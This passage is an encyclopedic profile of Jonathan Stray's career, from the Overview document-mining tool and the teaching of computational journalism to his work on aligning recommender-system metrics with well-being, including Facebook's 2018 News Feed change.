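# Jonathan Stray's career: from computational journalism to aligning recommender systems

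## Who is Jonathan Stray, and how did a graphics programmer become a journalist and teacher?

Jonathan Stray is a computer scientist and journalist, and a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded CHAI in 2016 to work out how to build AI systems that remain beneficial to people however capable they become. Stray spent nine years researching graphics at the software company Adobe before working as a news editor at the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, and then taught at Columbia University's journalism school and built software for reporters. Stray now writes on a personal website that the aim of the work is to make sure "that AI reduces destructive human conflict".

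Computational journalism is the use of computer science to report, analyse and distribute news, and also the reporting of how algorithms affect society. Examples include document mining, which is using software to sort a leak too large to read in full, and investigating how a retailer's software sets prices.

A recommender system, such as the Facebook news feed or Netflix's suggestions, is software that selects and orders items like posts, videos or news stories for each user. Its designers must choose something for it to maximize, and they often choose engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. The formula that scores the possible outputs is the system's objective function. Engagement in that formula is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome designers cannot measure directly, such as whether people found the time well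 spent.

Alignment means making an AI system act according to the values of the people it serves or affects. This is difficult because people can seldom write those values as a formula, and a system may be very effective at maximizing the wrong formula. Recommender alignment is the same task for recommender systems, where the goals of users, designers and society all matter.

### From Adobe to the Associated Press

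Stray started writing graphics software in high school and later took a master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto. The biographies don't date the degree. According to the author's note to *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (Stray, 2014), Stray worked in a research group at Adobe from 2000 to 2009, on products such as After Effects, a program for video animation and visual effects, and Flash, then a common format for web animation. Stray also led a number of research projects there, according to a 2012 speaker biography, Software and Art's *Jonathan Stray*.

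Journalism began in the time off. According to Software and Art, Stray travelled through Africa and Asia, started to write about what they saw and found work as a freelance. In 2009 they moved to Hong Kong and reported full-time, contributing to *Foreign Policy*, *The New York Times* and *China Daily*. They also studied: the University of Hong Kong's journalism school lists Stray as a Master of Journalism of 2010 in its own history, JMSC's *Equipment and multimedia production*. (Some later biographies, among them Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jonathan Stray*, call the degree an M.A.)

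From 2010 to 2012 Stray was Interactive Technology Editor at the AP's headquarters in New York, leading a team of developers and producers who made interactive news stories. In March 2011 Stray joined a seminar in Hong Kong by video link and told the story of the Japanese earthquake through maps, Twitter updates, photo essays, satellite images and animations of the tectonic plates. These pieces illustrate the genre, though JMSC does not credit them to the AP team. Stray also showed the seminar Meme Tracker, a project that followed phrases as they spread across the web, and suggested using it on Chinese data to study how information passes between languages. By then, prompted by a leak of Iraq war reports, Stray had already started work on Overview, a document-mining tool that won a Knight News Challenge award in 2011.

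While at the AP, in a reading list last updated in April 2011, Stray proposed a working definition of computational journalism as computer science applied to "the problems of public information, knowledge, and belief" by people who see their mission as outside both commerce and government. Stray distinguished it from data journalism, which is the work of obtaining and publishing data in the public interest. That work often needs no more than a spreadsheet, and using a computer isn't enough to make it computational.

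The definition also extended well beyond reporting. Stray's list of unsolved problems included tracing an online "fact" to its source, measuring how polarized a population is, and getting each story to the people it most concerns, or those best placed to act, when it matters most to them. The last is a problem for a recommender system, though its objective function would be very different from a count of clicks.

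### Teaching in Hong Kong and at Columbia

By 2013 Stray was teaching the subject in two cities. The Hong Kong course ran to eight recorded lectures, which CosmoLearning's *Computational Journalism* lists in order:

1. representing the world as data, and clustering it
2. text analysis
3. algorithmic filters
4. filters that combine software with people's likes, shares and votes
5. social network analysis
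6. how computers represent knowledge
7. drawing conclusions from data
8. security, surveillance and privacy

JMSC dates the postgraduate course to autumn 2013. But in February of that year, Durusau (2013), in *Computational Journalism*, quoted the course's own page, which gave the dates as January and February. Three students from Stray's first class there later built WeiboTrends, a site that tracked posts deleted from the Chinese network Sina Weibo. It drew more than 10,000 visitors in 36 hours, and China blocked it within a week.

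At Columbia, Stray taught students on a dual master's degree in computer science and journalism. The length of this period is uncertain, because Stray's website gives it as a decade but the dated records run only from 2013 to the autumn of 2018. The 2013 record, a conference biography, Online News Association's *Jonathan Stray*, describes Stray as a fellow of the university's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. An undated profile, Tow Center's *Jonathan Stray*, gives Stray's title as Senior Staff Associate.

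Stray recorded the last year of the Columbia course, *Frontiers of Computational Journalism*. The autumn 2018 entry in Columbia Journalism School's *Sample Syllabi* lists two big ideas: using computation to produce journalism, and doing journalism about computation. Dual-degree students had to finish with a reported project or a piece of research. About half the assignments required programming in Python, but Stray told the class that they would hardly look at the code. Students were judged on whether they could explain the result in writing.

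The opening lecture, Columbia Journalism School's *Algorithms: Text Analysis*, began with a practical problem in which an editor asks about voting patterns in Britain's House of Lords. The data cover about a thousand members and some 1,600 votes, so each member is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, which nobody can draw. Stray used principal components analysis, which finds the direction from which the points appear most spread out and flattens the data along it, much as a photograph flattens a scene. Two groups that overlap when seen from a bad angle can be told apart from a good one.

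In the same lecture, Stray defined the field more broadly than in 2011. Some former students had gone to work on Facebook's news feed, and Stray considered this part of the course's purpose, which was to train "someone who builds the infrastructure of the public square" as well as newsroom reporters. This is hard to reconcile with the older definition, which had placed computational journalists outside commerce. News organizations had also been using computational methods for commercial purposes. One of Stray's examples was a *Washington Post* model that used a story's early performance, over perhaps half an hour, to predict whether it would go viral. Stray said that some of the most advanced machine learning in journalism was on the business side.

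The third week of Stray's course covered recommender systems as a type of filter, his term for anything that picks content, from a newspaper's front page to a search engine. In Columbia Journalism School's *Algorithms: Filter Design*, the class estimated how narrow such a filter has to be. English-language publishers put out between a hundred thousand and a hundred million items a day, and a person opens about ten, so between one item in ten thousand and one in ten million gets through. Stray concluded that no one can keep up with all the news and that no selection of ten items can represent it, which holds at either end of the range. A filter therefore needs some rule for choosing items, and people have to decide what that rule should favour.

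Stray then built up such rules from simple ones. If a site sorts comments by their votes, those at the top collect still more votes because more people see them. Reddit's later method treats the votes so far as a sample of how all users would vote, and ranks each comment by the lower end of the confidence interval for its share of upvotes. For *n* votes with an observed share *p*, that lower end is

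(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A comment with three upvotes out of three scores 0.44. One with 200 out of 300 scores 0.61 and ranks above it, because three votes are very little evidence. The penalty fades as more people vote.

Amazon, Netflix and Facebook build on a method called collaborative filtering. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, most of it empty. The software finds items that the same people rated alike, uses them to predict the missing ratings, and shows each user the items with the highest predictions. It never examines what an item contains, so it works for hairbrushes as well as for films. A purchase, click, comment or share can serve as a rating, which is how engagement comes to shape what the system recommends. Stray warned the class that a user who saw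 a post and ignored it differs from one who never saw it, but both leave the same blank in the table unless the designers separate the two cases.

### What data can and cannot show

The fourth week covered measurement, which Stray called the most neglected subject in statistics. They had written a book on it for the Tow Center, *The Curious Journalist's Guide to Data*. The Journalist's Resource dates the book to 2016 and recommends it to teachers of data reporting. Stray argues that data come from people's choices about what to count and how to count it, so a number can support a story only if the reporter knows how it was produced.

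Stray illustrated the argument with official statistics in Columbia Journalism School's *Quantification and Statistical Inference*. The United States government publishes six unemployment rates. After the recession of the late 2000s, the headline rate fell slowly, and the rate that includes people working part-time because they can't find a full-time job fell even more slowly, so a reporter's choice of rate changes the story. Sampling error matters as much. When the monthly survey shows a gain of 200,000 jobs, the margin of error is more than 100,000 either way, and Stray called it "a crime" that the press reports the figure with such authority.

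Race on the American census was a harder case. In 1940, census takers decided a person's race by appearance and a set of rules about ancestry, and they missed many people, especially Native Americans. The census later let people describe themselves. This gives a far better count of Native Americans, but Stray thought an observer's judgement might be more useful for studying how appearance affects the way people are treated. The book's chapter on the subject includes the story of a reporter who joined two databases and lost every Hispanic name, because one recorded Hispanic as a race and the other as an ethnicity. Stray still told the class that even contested measures of income or intelligence give useful information to people who understand their limits.

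In the fifth week Stray began two weeks on algorithmic accountability, the investigation of software that makes decisions about people. Columbia Journalism School's *Algorithmic Accountability and Discrimination* centred on *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica into software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Stray had introduced the theme in the first week with a smaller case, in which reporters found that the office supplier Staples charged different prices by postal code, generally more away from city centres. Since people in cities tend to be richer, poorer customers were paying more for the same goods. Stray guessed that nobody at the company had intended this, and that an algorithm had adjusted prices to raise sales.

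### ProPublica and Workbench

Stray's website lists a past job as a data journalist at ProPublica, without dates, and the Online News Association's biography shows that they had contributed to it by 2013. Stray did statistical work for *Surgeon Scorecard*, which ProPublica published in 2015. In describing the project to students, they said it was the first publication of surgical complication rates that named the doctors. The team began with five years of records, some 70 million rows, from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. It kept only elective operations and adjusted the results for differences between patients, so that surgeons who took on sicker people would not look worse.

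Stray told the class that the scorecard was very controversial and that it advanced the case for publishing surgeons' results, which patient-safety advocates had been making for twenty years. One entry shown in class illustrates how little evidence there can be about an individual surgeon. The surgeon had done 83 knee replacements, with a complication rate of about 2% and wide error bars. Two per cent of 83 is fewer than two patients, so one more complication would have raised the raw rate by more than half.

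Stray's other large project at Columbia was leading the development of Workbench, a visual programming system for data journalism. Users assemble the steps of an analysis on screen instead of writing code. Stray described it as a tool for data journalism "without coding" in *Jonathan Stray*, a profile in The New Modality, a magazine they advised. Workbench served a different audience from the course, whose students could already program. By the time of the profile, Stray had left Columbia for a research fellowship at the Partnership on AI, studying how optimization affects society. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil-society groups.

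## What was Overview, and what did building it teach?

In October 2010 WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, released the Iraq War Logs, a set of 391,832 American military reports. Reporters at the AP, where Stray was then an editor, spent weeks searching them by keyword. Stray told Nieman Lab that at a minute per report, one person would need about three years of full-time work to read them all. Keyword search is much faster, but it only finds what a reporter thinks to search for. Stray wanted software that would show reporters what a collection contained before they knew what to look for.

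### One month of the war in a picture

Late in 2010 Stray and a colleague, Julian Burgess, drew each of the 11,616 reports from December 2006, the bloodiest month of the war, as a dot. Stray explained in *A full-text visualization of the Iraq War Logs* that their software linked reports with similar wording and pulled the linked dots together, so a dot's position had nothing to do with geography. Its colour showed the type of incident, which military staff had entered at the time. The software ignored that label when it placed the dots, so any match between colour and cluster was a real pattern in the reports.

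The large central cluster was made up of "criminal event" reports that all contained the word "corpse". A nearby group was labelled "blindfolded", "feet" and "hands", which Stray connected with sectarian killings. Another cluster, about tanker trucks, showed at least several dozen incidents across Iraq in which tankers were used as weapons, although the picture did not separate explosions from attempts and threats.

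The picture showed roughly what the month consisted of, but Stray admitted that it wasn't a story in the usual sense. The press had already reported on the tankers. In *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, he was harsher and called the early demonstration "all smoke and mirrors", because nobody else could have run the code and it wasn't clear how a reporter would get from a pattern to a story.

The trial was enough to raise money. In June 2011 the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism, awarded the AP $475,000 to build Overview with Stray as project lead. Knight Foundation's *Announcing the 2011 Knight News Challenge Winners* (2011) lists Overview among 16 projects chosen from more than 1,600 applications. Most of the grant was to pay for two developers. The AP's proposal, which Stray reproduced in *Overview*, promised a tool that would answer the question "what's in there?" and find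 stories that journalists didn't know existed. Associated Press' *AP gets Knight funding to create journalistic tool* (2011) said the trial had scanned 400,000 documents, but the picture covered about 3% of that number.

### How Overview sorts documents

Overview relies on standard search-engine techniques. Stray explained them to reporters in *How a computer can organize thousands of documents for a reporter* (MediaShift, 2013), arguing that anyone who lets a computer help decide what to read should understand how it does so.

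The software first converts the text to lower case, removes punctuation and common words such as "the", and counts the words that remain. It then represents each document as a vector, a list of numbers with one place for every word in the collection. The vectors for the war-log picture had more than 17,000 places, nearly all zero for any one report. Word counts don't record word order, so "soldiers shot civilians" and "civilians shot soldiers" have the same counts. Stray accepted this loss because word order seldom matters for identifying a document's topic. Overview also counts pairs of neighbouring words, which lets it pick up names and short phrases.

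Next the software weights each count by how rare the word is. The formula is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

weight = *tf* × ln(*N*/*df*),

where *tf* is how often the word occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents and *df* is the number that contain the word. Suppose that a collection has 1,000 reports, with "corpse" in 50 of them and "patrol" in 900. Each "corpse" then has a weight of ln 20 = 3.00 and each "patrol" a weight of ln(10/9) = 0.105, so one "corpse" counts for as much as 28 "patrols".

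To compare two documents, the software computes their cosine similarity. It multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The similarity is 1 if the two documents use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. If report A contains "corpse" twice and "patrol" once, and report B contains "corpse" once and "patrol" three times, their similarity on raw counts is (2 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√5 × √10) = 0.71. With the weights, the vectors become (5.99, 0.105) and (3.00, 0.316), and the similarity rises to 0.996, because both reports mention a corpse and few others do.

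The weights can also lower the similarity between documents. Report C mentions "patrol" three times and no corpse. Its similarity to B is 0.95 on raw counts but only 0.10 with the weights. The war-log picture linked two reports only if their similarity was above 0.6, so the weights prevent a link between a routine patrol report and the murder reports.

Overview then uses these similarities to sort the documents into folders and subfolders, which it displays as a tree. In a set of 6,849 leaked American diplomatic cables about Venezuela, one of the top-level folders covered oil and big business, with one subfolder on the oil industry and another on banks and finance. Overview labels each folder with its most characteristic words, and later versions also show whether some, most or all of the folder's documents contain each word.

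In the last step, the reporter can attach tags such as "important" to a document or a whole folder. The tags appear as colours on the tree and show where the reporter has already looked. They also let the reporter ignore the computer's categories, which is often necessary because there are many sensible ways to divide the same collection.

### What reporters did with it

*Overview* (Brehmer, Ingram and colleagues, 2014) studied six investigations from February 2012 to December 2013, using interviews, logs of each journalist's clicks and the tagged documents. Stray co-wrote the paper with three researchers from the University of British Columbia and was also the journalist in the first case. The other five journalists had started using the Overview tool unprompted. Five of the six investigations led to published stories.

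Stray's case was the closest to what the grant proposal had imagined. It concerned 666 reports, 4,500 pages in all, on shootings by private security contractors in Iraq. Stray knew of a few notorious incidents and wanted to find out what the contractors did the rest of the time. They sorted the reports with 28 tags, and read and classified a random sample of 50. The documents showed the contractors firing mostly at approaching civilian vehicles, for fear of suicide bombers. Only about 2% of the 5,648 protected motorcades in 2007 involved a shooting, as Stray recounts in *You Got the Documents. Now What?*

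One other journalist who wanted a summary was a *Daily Beast* reporter. After the Newtown school shooting, the reporter used Overview to compare 1,278 comments from gun owners and non-owners, but ended up reading nearly all of them anyway.

The other four journalists already had a suspicion and were looking for evidence. Jarrel Wade of the *Tulsa World* had a tip about the police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and the companies that sold them equipment. Wade's records request produced 5,996 emails by the study's count, or about 8,000 by Wade's. Over 18 days, Wade worked through the tree from left to right, opening roughly 70% of the emails and tagging 92%. Wade (2012), in *How the Tulsa World Used AP's Overview*, guessed that the same work would have taken four reporters working full-time. Nobody tested that guess, but the folders clearly saved effort by letting Wade tag hundreds of near-identical service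 requests in batches.

Wade's account also contains the best evidence of what the method can't do. One crucial email discussed officers accepting payments for travel from a company that had sold the police millions of dollars' worth of equipment. It contained almost none of Wade's keywords and mentioned only two people who appeared in the other emails, so the software had little to match. Clustering is good at clearing away similar documents, but Wade still had to go through all the small branches of the tree to look for emails that Overview couldn't group with any others.

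Clustering did better where the text was damaged. An AP reporter had 8,680 scanned pages of correspondence between vice-presidential candidate Paul Ryan and federal agencies. Text-recognition software had made so many errors that keyword searches failed, but enough words survived for Overview to group the pages. In half a day, the reporter isolated 176 pages of letters that Ryan had signed.

A journalist in Dallas had already read 4,653 emails about a state government's response to an emergency and published a story. She used Overview to check that she had missed nothing, then examined four more collections. After using it for 12 hours over several weeks, she decided not to write a follow-up. She estimated that reaching this decision without Overview would have taken more than a week. Brehmer and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, although they recorded her confidence, not whether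 there was anything left to find.

The New York case raises the same doubt. A reporter wanted to confirm that the state legislature had passed no bill to increase oversight of police misconduct, and loaded 1,680 proposed and passed bills into Overview. In about four hours over three days, the reporter read every title and its keywords, and opened the bills that looked interesting. The reporter marked a folder of 732 similarly titled bills as irrelevant, except for any that had another tag. Several relevant bills had come up repeatedly, but none had passed. The finding took up one paragraph of a story that became a finalist for the 2014 Pulitzer Prize. Brehmer and colleagues describe the result as proof that no such bill existed. That is a little strong, because the method relied mainly on titles, though these were long and descriptive.

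These cases changed the researchers' view of what the tool was for. They had expected journalists to "explore" a collection, but found that most were trying to verify something. The limits of keyword search had prompted the project, yet the Dallas reporter relied on it more and more. The team had only just added search to Overview, and 14 of her 31 tags came from search results.

Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was favourable to Overview. The five outside journalists joined the study after contacting Stray with technical questions, so the study left out people who had tried Overview and given up. At the time, several hundred journalists had accounts and about 200 people used the tool each month, but the researchers knew of only nine published stories that had used it.

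### Why the early versions failed

The AP had warned in its proposal that importing and cleaning documents is often a bigger obstacle than finding the right algorithm. Experience with the prototype supported this. At a data journalism conference in 2012, Stray led attendees through installing it, and only 3 of the 20 who tried got it working. Many had never used a command line, where the user types instructions instead of clicking.

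The team rewrote Overview as a website, and for many months nobody used that either. So they asked five journalists to try it and talk through what they were doing. All five found it confusing, and some didn't realize that the lines of keywords on the screen were documents they could open.

The team also removed the picture that had started the project, a scatterplot that early versions showed beside the tree, with documents as dots. Stray wrote that the usage logs and interviews showed no one using it. Brehmer and colleagues record one exception, Wade, who used the dots to find emails without a tag, and the team added a button for that purpose. The team also removed a control that hid the tree's smaller branches. Many users had never understood that it was hiding anything, which was a serious fault for anyone trying to establish that a document did not exist.

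The team found it harder to give up their clustering algorithm, a fast one they had developed themselves and were proud of. It sampled the links between very similar documents and grouped the documents they connected, but it produced so many tiny clusters that a folder could contain hundreds of sub-folders. They replaced it with k-means, a textbook method that starts with *k* points as centres, assigns each document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Overview applies k-means to one folder after another and makes at most five sub-folders each time.

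Stray conceded that the new tree was less faithful to the structure of the data, but argued that this did not matter, because reporters had to be able to navigate the tree, trust it and explain to others how it worked. The new tree probably has a drawback for investigations like Wade's, because k-means assigns every document to some group, and an email that resembles nothing else is less likely to get a small branch to itself.

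Researchers in text analysis judged their algorithms by abstract statistical scores, which don't measure whether the output makes sense to the person reading it. Building Overview led Stray to tell them to optimize for users' needs instead, even though such needs are "squishy and hard to measure". He returned to the problem of choosing a measure when he later wrote about recommender systems.

Overview supports part of this lesson better than the rest. An algorithm's score makes no difference to people who can't load their documents. The case for k-means is weaker, because by the summer of 2013 the team had also redesigned the interface, made it easier to import files and added keyword search. Reporters then began to finish stories with Overview, but nobody can say how much the new clustering contributed. Scores also have an advantage, because a programmer can compute one after every change,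 while the team needed more than two years to learn what reporters wanted.

### From Overview to artificial intelligence

Stray's November 2016 paper *What do Journalists do with Documents?* reviewed every story completed with Overview, plus five for which journalists had used their own language-processing code. His advice to computer scientists included "search, not exploration", the reverse of Overview's original pitch. Reporters usually knew what they were looking for, but it might be something like corruption, which they couldn't find just by searching for the word. Stray also asked for software that could handle badly scanned pages and jargon, better ways to count documents of a given type, and results that a journalist could defend in public.

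In *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Investigative Journalism*, Stray (2019) widened the question to AI in general and found that only a few investigations had used it, in fairly narrow ways. One obstacle was cost, since a company can use the same model for years but a reporter may need it for a single story. There are also seldom enough examples to train a model on. Governments and companies hold much of the relevant data and have to be persuaded or paid to release it. Newsworthiness also depends on social and political judgements that are difficult to write into a program.

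Accuracy was another obstacle, because a false accusation can be libellous. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Stray points out that a model that is right 95% of the time would make 5,000 mistakes over 100,000 documents. When the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* investigated doctors who had sexually abused patients, it used machine learning to cut more than 100,000 disciplinary records to about 6,000 likely cases, and its reporters then read those themselves. Stray expected the best near-term uses to be in preparing data, such as extracting figures from thousands of differently designed forms or working out whether two records refer to the same person.

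Language models have since made some of this out of date. In 2019 Stray wrote that AI could not yet summarize legal documents, and that language software needed hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from. A reporter can now ask a general-purpose model for a summary without training it first. Online Journalism Blog's *Words as data* (2026) says Google's Pinpoint and NotebookLM make text analysis easier than ever for journalists. The Colombian outlet Cuestión Pública has a system that searches its past investigations and drafts background for breaking news, cutting the work from hours to minutes.

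That example comes from *AI applications in investigative journalism*, a review of 44 studies that the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) published in June 2026. The review also shows that much of Stray's argument still holds. Investigations still depend on records that are incomplete or withheld, and better models don't change that. Many tools still serve a single project. Some newsrooms have abandoned systems that otherwise performed well because those systems invented facts. Many investigative teams choose simpler methods over more powerful ones because people can check how the simpler methods work, much as Overview's developers chose k-means. However, some of the research that CNTI cites dates from 2015, so part of its evidence concerns far weaker systems than today's.

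An undated fact sheet on Overview by Adam Hooper, one of its developers, in Influence Mapping's *Demos*, lists about 200 users a week, 32 million documents, income from grants and contracts, and "No plan" for sustainability. The public server closed on 1 August 2021, according to Overview Docs, the project's own instructions. The code is still online and anyone can run it on their own computer, but they have to install it from a command line.

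## How did questions about news filters lead to recommender alignment?

In the summer of 2012, when few reporters could yet get Overview to run, Stray wrote several columns for Nieman Lab about software that chooses the news. Three from June and July discuss problems that Stray returned to eight years later when writing about Facebook and YouTube.

### Three columns on news filters

The June column's thesis is its title, *There's no such thing as an objective filter* (Stray, 2012). On their own website, Stray similarly argued that nobody can write a search engine without a clear idea of what a good result is, and that this idea is an editorial judgement. Google had once called its results objective but was coming to describe them as its opinion.

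In Nieman Lab's *Are we stuck in filter bubbles?* (2012), Stray examined the fear, popularized by the writer Eli Pariser, that personalized software would show people only what they already agreed with. Amazon's sales data showed that most people bought either liberal or conservative political books, but not both. Stray wanted experiments because the data couldn't settle whether filters had caused this division or people who were already divided had chosen different filters.

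Facebook had recently run an experiment involving 250 million users and 73 million web addresses. Its researchers hid certain links from a control group and measured how much seeing a link in the news feed led people to share it. People were more likely to share links from close friends, but most people have many more distant friends than close ones, so most of the sharing that the feed prompted came from distant friends' links. Stray thought this weakened the case that filter bubbles exist, though the study covered every kind of link, and people might be choosier about politics than about cat pictures.

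Stray also wanted critics to state their goal. Anyone who hopes to reduce polarization by fixing filters has to assume that filters cause political segregation, that opposing views make people less extreme, and that nothing more direct would work better. Even "diversity" was too vague a goal to program. Stray preferred to show readers a map of what was available and let them choose, an approach Stray called the core idea behind Overview.

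Two weeks later, in Nieman Lab's *Who should see what when?* (2012), Stray argued that different people should see different stories, since the AP alone put out about 15,000 text stories a day. As a goal, Stray proposed that a person should see a story if they go looking for it (interest), if it affects them or a community they belong to (effects), or if they might be able to do something about it (agency). Agency can apply to people an event doesn't affect, such as a politician who needs to know about a new factory in another city. It can also be a reason to hold a story back until the reader is able to act.

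Stray complained that the people building personalized news were mostly technologists who treated the choice of stories as "a sort of clickthrough-optimization problem". A click is some evidence that a story interests the reader, but not that it affects them or that they could act on it. Stray suggested better search and subscriptions to serve readers' interests, and marketers' targeting methods to find the people a story affects. Stray had no comparable tool for finding the people who could act on a story, and no rule for weighing interest, effect and ability to act against one another, so a programmer could not yet have built a filter based on these principles.

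### The fellowship at the Partnership on AI

The start date of Stray's fellowship at the Partnership on AI is uncertain. The Partnership launched its fellowship programme in 2019 (Partnership on AI, *PAI 2019 Annual Report*, 2020), and Stray's dated publications there run from April 2020 to January 2021. The fellowship had ended by 1 June 2021, when CHAI (2021) announced Stray's arrival as a visiting scholar.

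The Partnership on AI's first multi-year grants came from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*. Foundations also contribute, and an older list of funders published by the Partnership includes the Knight Foundation, which had paid for Overview. Companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats, and the directors do not decide the findings of individual projects.

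Stray worked on a project called "What Are You Optimizing For?", which aimed to document the metrics AI designers were using and to make measures of human outcomes, such as well-being, a normal part of their work. *Better Metrics, Shared Prosperity* (Cavello, Klinova and Stray, 2020) described the project as covering both algorithms and the teams that run them.

### Alignment for today's systems

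Research on AI alignment had mostly concerned future machines with general intelligence. In *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Stray (2020) argued that existing "narrow" systems, built for one kind of task, already had an alignment problem. Designers had given them obvious goals such as engagement and efficiency, and pursuing those goals had harmful side effects. A feed that maximizes engagement may favour clickbait and outrage. Scheduling software that maximizes efficiency may give workers erratic hours, and software that maximizes profit may charge poorer people more, as in the Staples case that Stray taught at Columbia.

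Stray thought narrow alignment should be much easier than the general problem, because researchers can watch how existing systems behave and learn from the results. It was worth doing for its own sake and might also help with general AI. On the Partnership on AI blog, Stray set out a process with five steps:

1. Choose a well-being metric, perhaps from an existing framework. The people the system affects should have the most say at this stage.
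2. Define a proxy metric that designers can collect data on, that covers only the people affected, and that they can estimate for an output the system has not yet produced.
3. Judge the team that runs the system by this metric.
4. Let the team build the metric into the objective function, or find other changes to the product that improve it.
5. Keep checking that the metric still suits the circumstances and isn't causing side effects of its own.

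The first step can draw on decades of research. Governments already ask people in surveys how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Answers don't depend much on passing moods, and the question works similarly across cultures. But a recommender can't use this question to rank posts, because it has to score each one before the user sees it. The second step therefore needs a measure that software can predict.

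The fourth step usually means adding a term to a formula. Stray (2021), in *Beyond Engagement*, explains that most recommenders predict several kinds of behaviour, give each a weight and add them up, and that designers can include a predicted survey answer in the same way. A simplified version is

score = *a* × P(comment) + *b* × P(user calls the post worth their time),

where P is a predicted probability and *a* and *b* are the weights. Suppose that a quarrelsome post has a 20% chance of a comment and a 30% chance of a good survey answer, and a friend's news has chances of 5% and 80%. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 0, the quarrel wins by 2.0 to 0.5. If *b* is 2, it still wins, by 2.6 to 2.1. The friend's news comes first only when *b* is above 3. Designers can therefore add a well-being term and still leave the ranking unchanged.

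Stray developed the process in a journal article, *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020). The main addition was that a company should decide which community's well-being counts before choosing a metric. That community may include people who don't use the product, such as residents of a quiet street that a navigation app fills with cars. Satisfying each user separately does not guarantee a good result for a town or a discussion group. Stray also asked for transparency throughout, because outsiders can't take part in decisions they don't know about.

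### Facebook and YouTube

Stray's main example was a change Facebook made in late 2017 and early 2018. Stray reconstructed it from company posts, published research and a call with investors. In December 2017, two Facebook researchers wrote that scrolling passively through posts could make people feel worse, while interacting with people they cared about could do them good. The following month, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing product teams' goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions."

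Facebook measured these interactions by asking a panel of thousands of people what they had found meaningful. By Stray's account, Facebook used the answers to build a model that predicted whether a post would lead to such an interaction, and the News Feed then ranked those posts higher. Facebook used meaningful interactions as a proxy for well-being, and changed both the team's target and the objective function. This matches most of Stray's five steps, but there is no record of Facebook asking users which metric to choose.

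Zuckerberg told investors that time spent on Facebook had fallen by roughly 5% in the last quarter of 2017, or about 50 million hours a day. That figure concerned the company's video product, not the News Feed. In the journal article, Stray attributes the fall to the new metric, which is a little too strong because Zuckerberg also mentioned "other quality changes". The fall suggests that the company would accept less engagement, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that anyone felt better.

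Stray relied mainly on *Measure What Matters*, a 2017 book by the investor John Doerr, for his account of YouTube. From 2012 to 2016 YouTube was trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, and in 2016 its engineers found around 150 small changes that increased watch time, some by as little as 0.2%. It also stopped recommending some tabloid-style videos, even though this reduced watch time at first. Watch time in the affected group was down by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising. From 2015 the company also surveyed viewers about whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations.

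Stray used the tabloid case to argue that well-being and profit need not conflict. A test on past data will always show that adding a second goal costs money, because it assumes that customers won't change their behaviour, but YouTube's viewers did. This is only one example, though, told by a YouTube vice president in a book about the benefits of setting targets, and Stray warned that companies couldn't generally expect such a result.

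Stray thought the biggest weakness in both companies' work was the lack of any public evaluation. Facebook had not published what happened to its users' well-being, and the evidence linking meaningful interactions to well-being came from earlier studies of active and passive use. YouTube had not explained what its measures of satisfaction and responsibility were meant to achieve. Both companies' parents were funding the Partnership at the time, which Stray's articles disclose. The journal article adds that neither company paid for it.

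### What Facebook's own documents showed

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents about the 2018 change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). The article describes an email in which Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told a Facebook executive that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest, which encouraged publishers to make more of them. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone.

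Facebook's researchers had found the same pattern. According to passages in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021), publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because posts that drew comments and reactions did well on the platform. Staff warned that the change was making Facebook "an angrier place", the opposite of what it was meant to do.

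Some evidence had been public for longer. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported figures from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on abortion, religion and guns did well and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages. Nieman Lab cautioned that such material might have risen even without the algorithm. Stray doesn't mention these figures in his 2020 post.

The documents partly fill the gap that Stray had complained about, and they count against Facebook's version of the method. The panel may have measured something worthwhile, but publishers could see that comments and reactions brought them readers, and angry arguments produce many of both. Stray had warned in 2020 that people learn to game any measure that becomes a target (Goodhart's law), but had also offered the reassurance that people supervise these systems and can change the objective. That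 safeguard works only if someone with the power to change the objective is willing to do so. Hagey and Horwitz report that people at Facebook noticed the problem and proposed fixes, but Zuckerberg resisted them.

Stray's publications from the fellowship all came before the *Journal*'s report, but by January 2021 he was already looking for better information than Facebook and YouTube were using.

### From fixing one problem at a time to learning values

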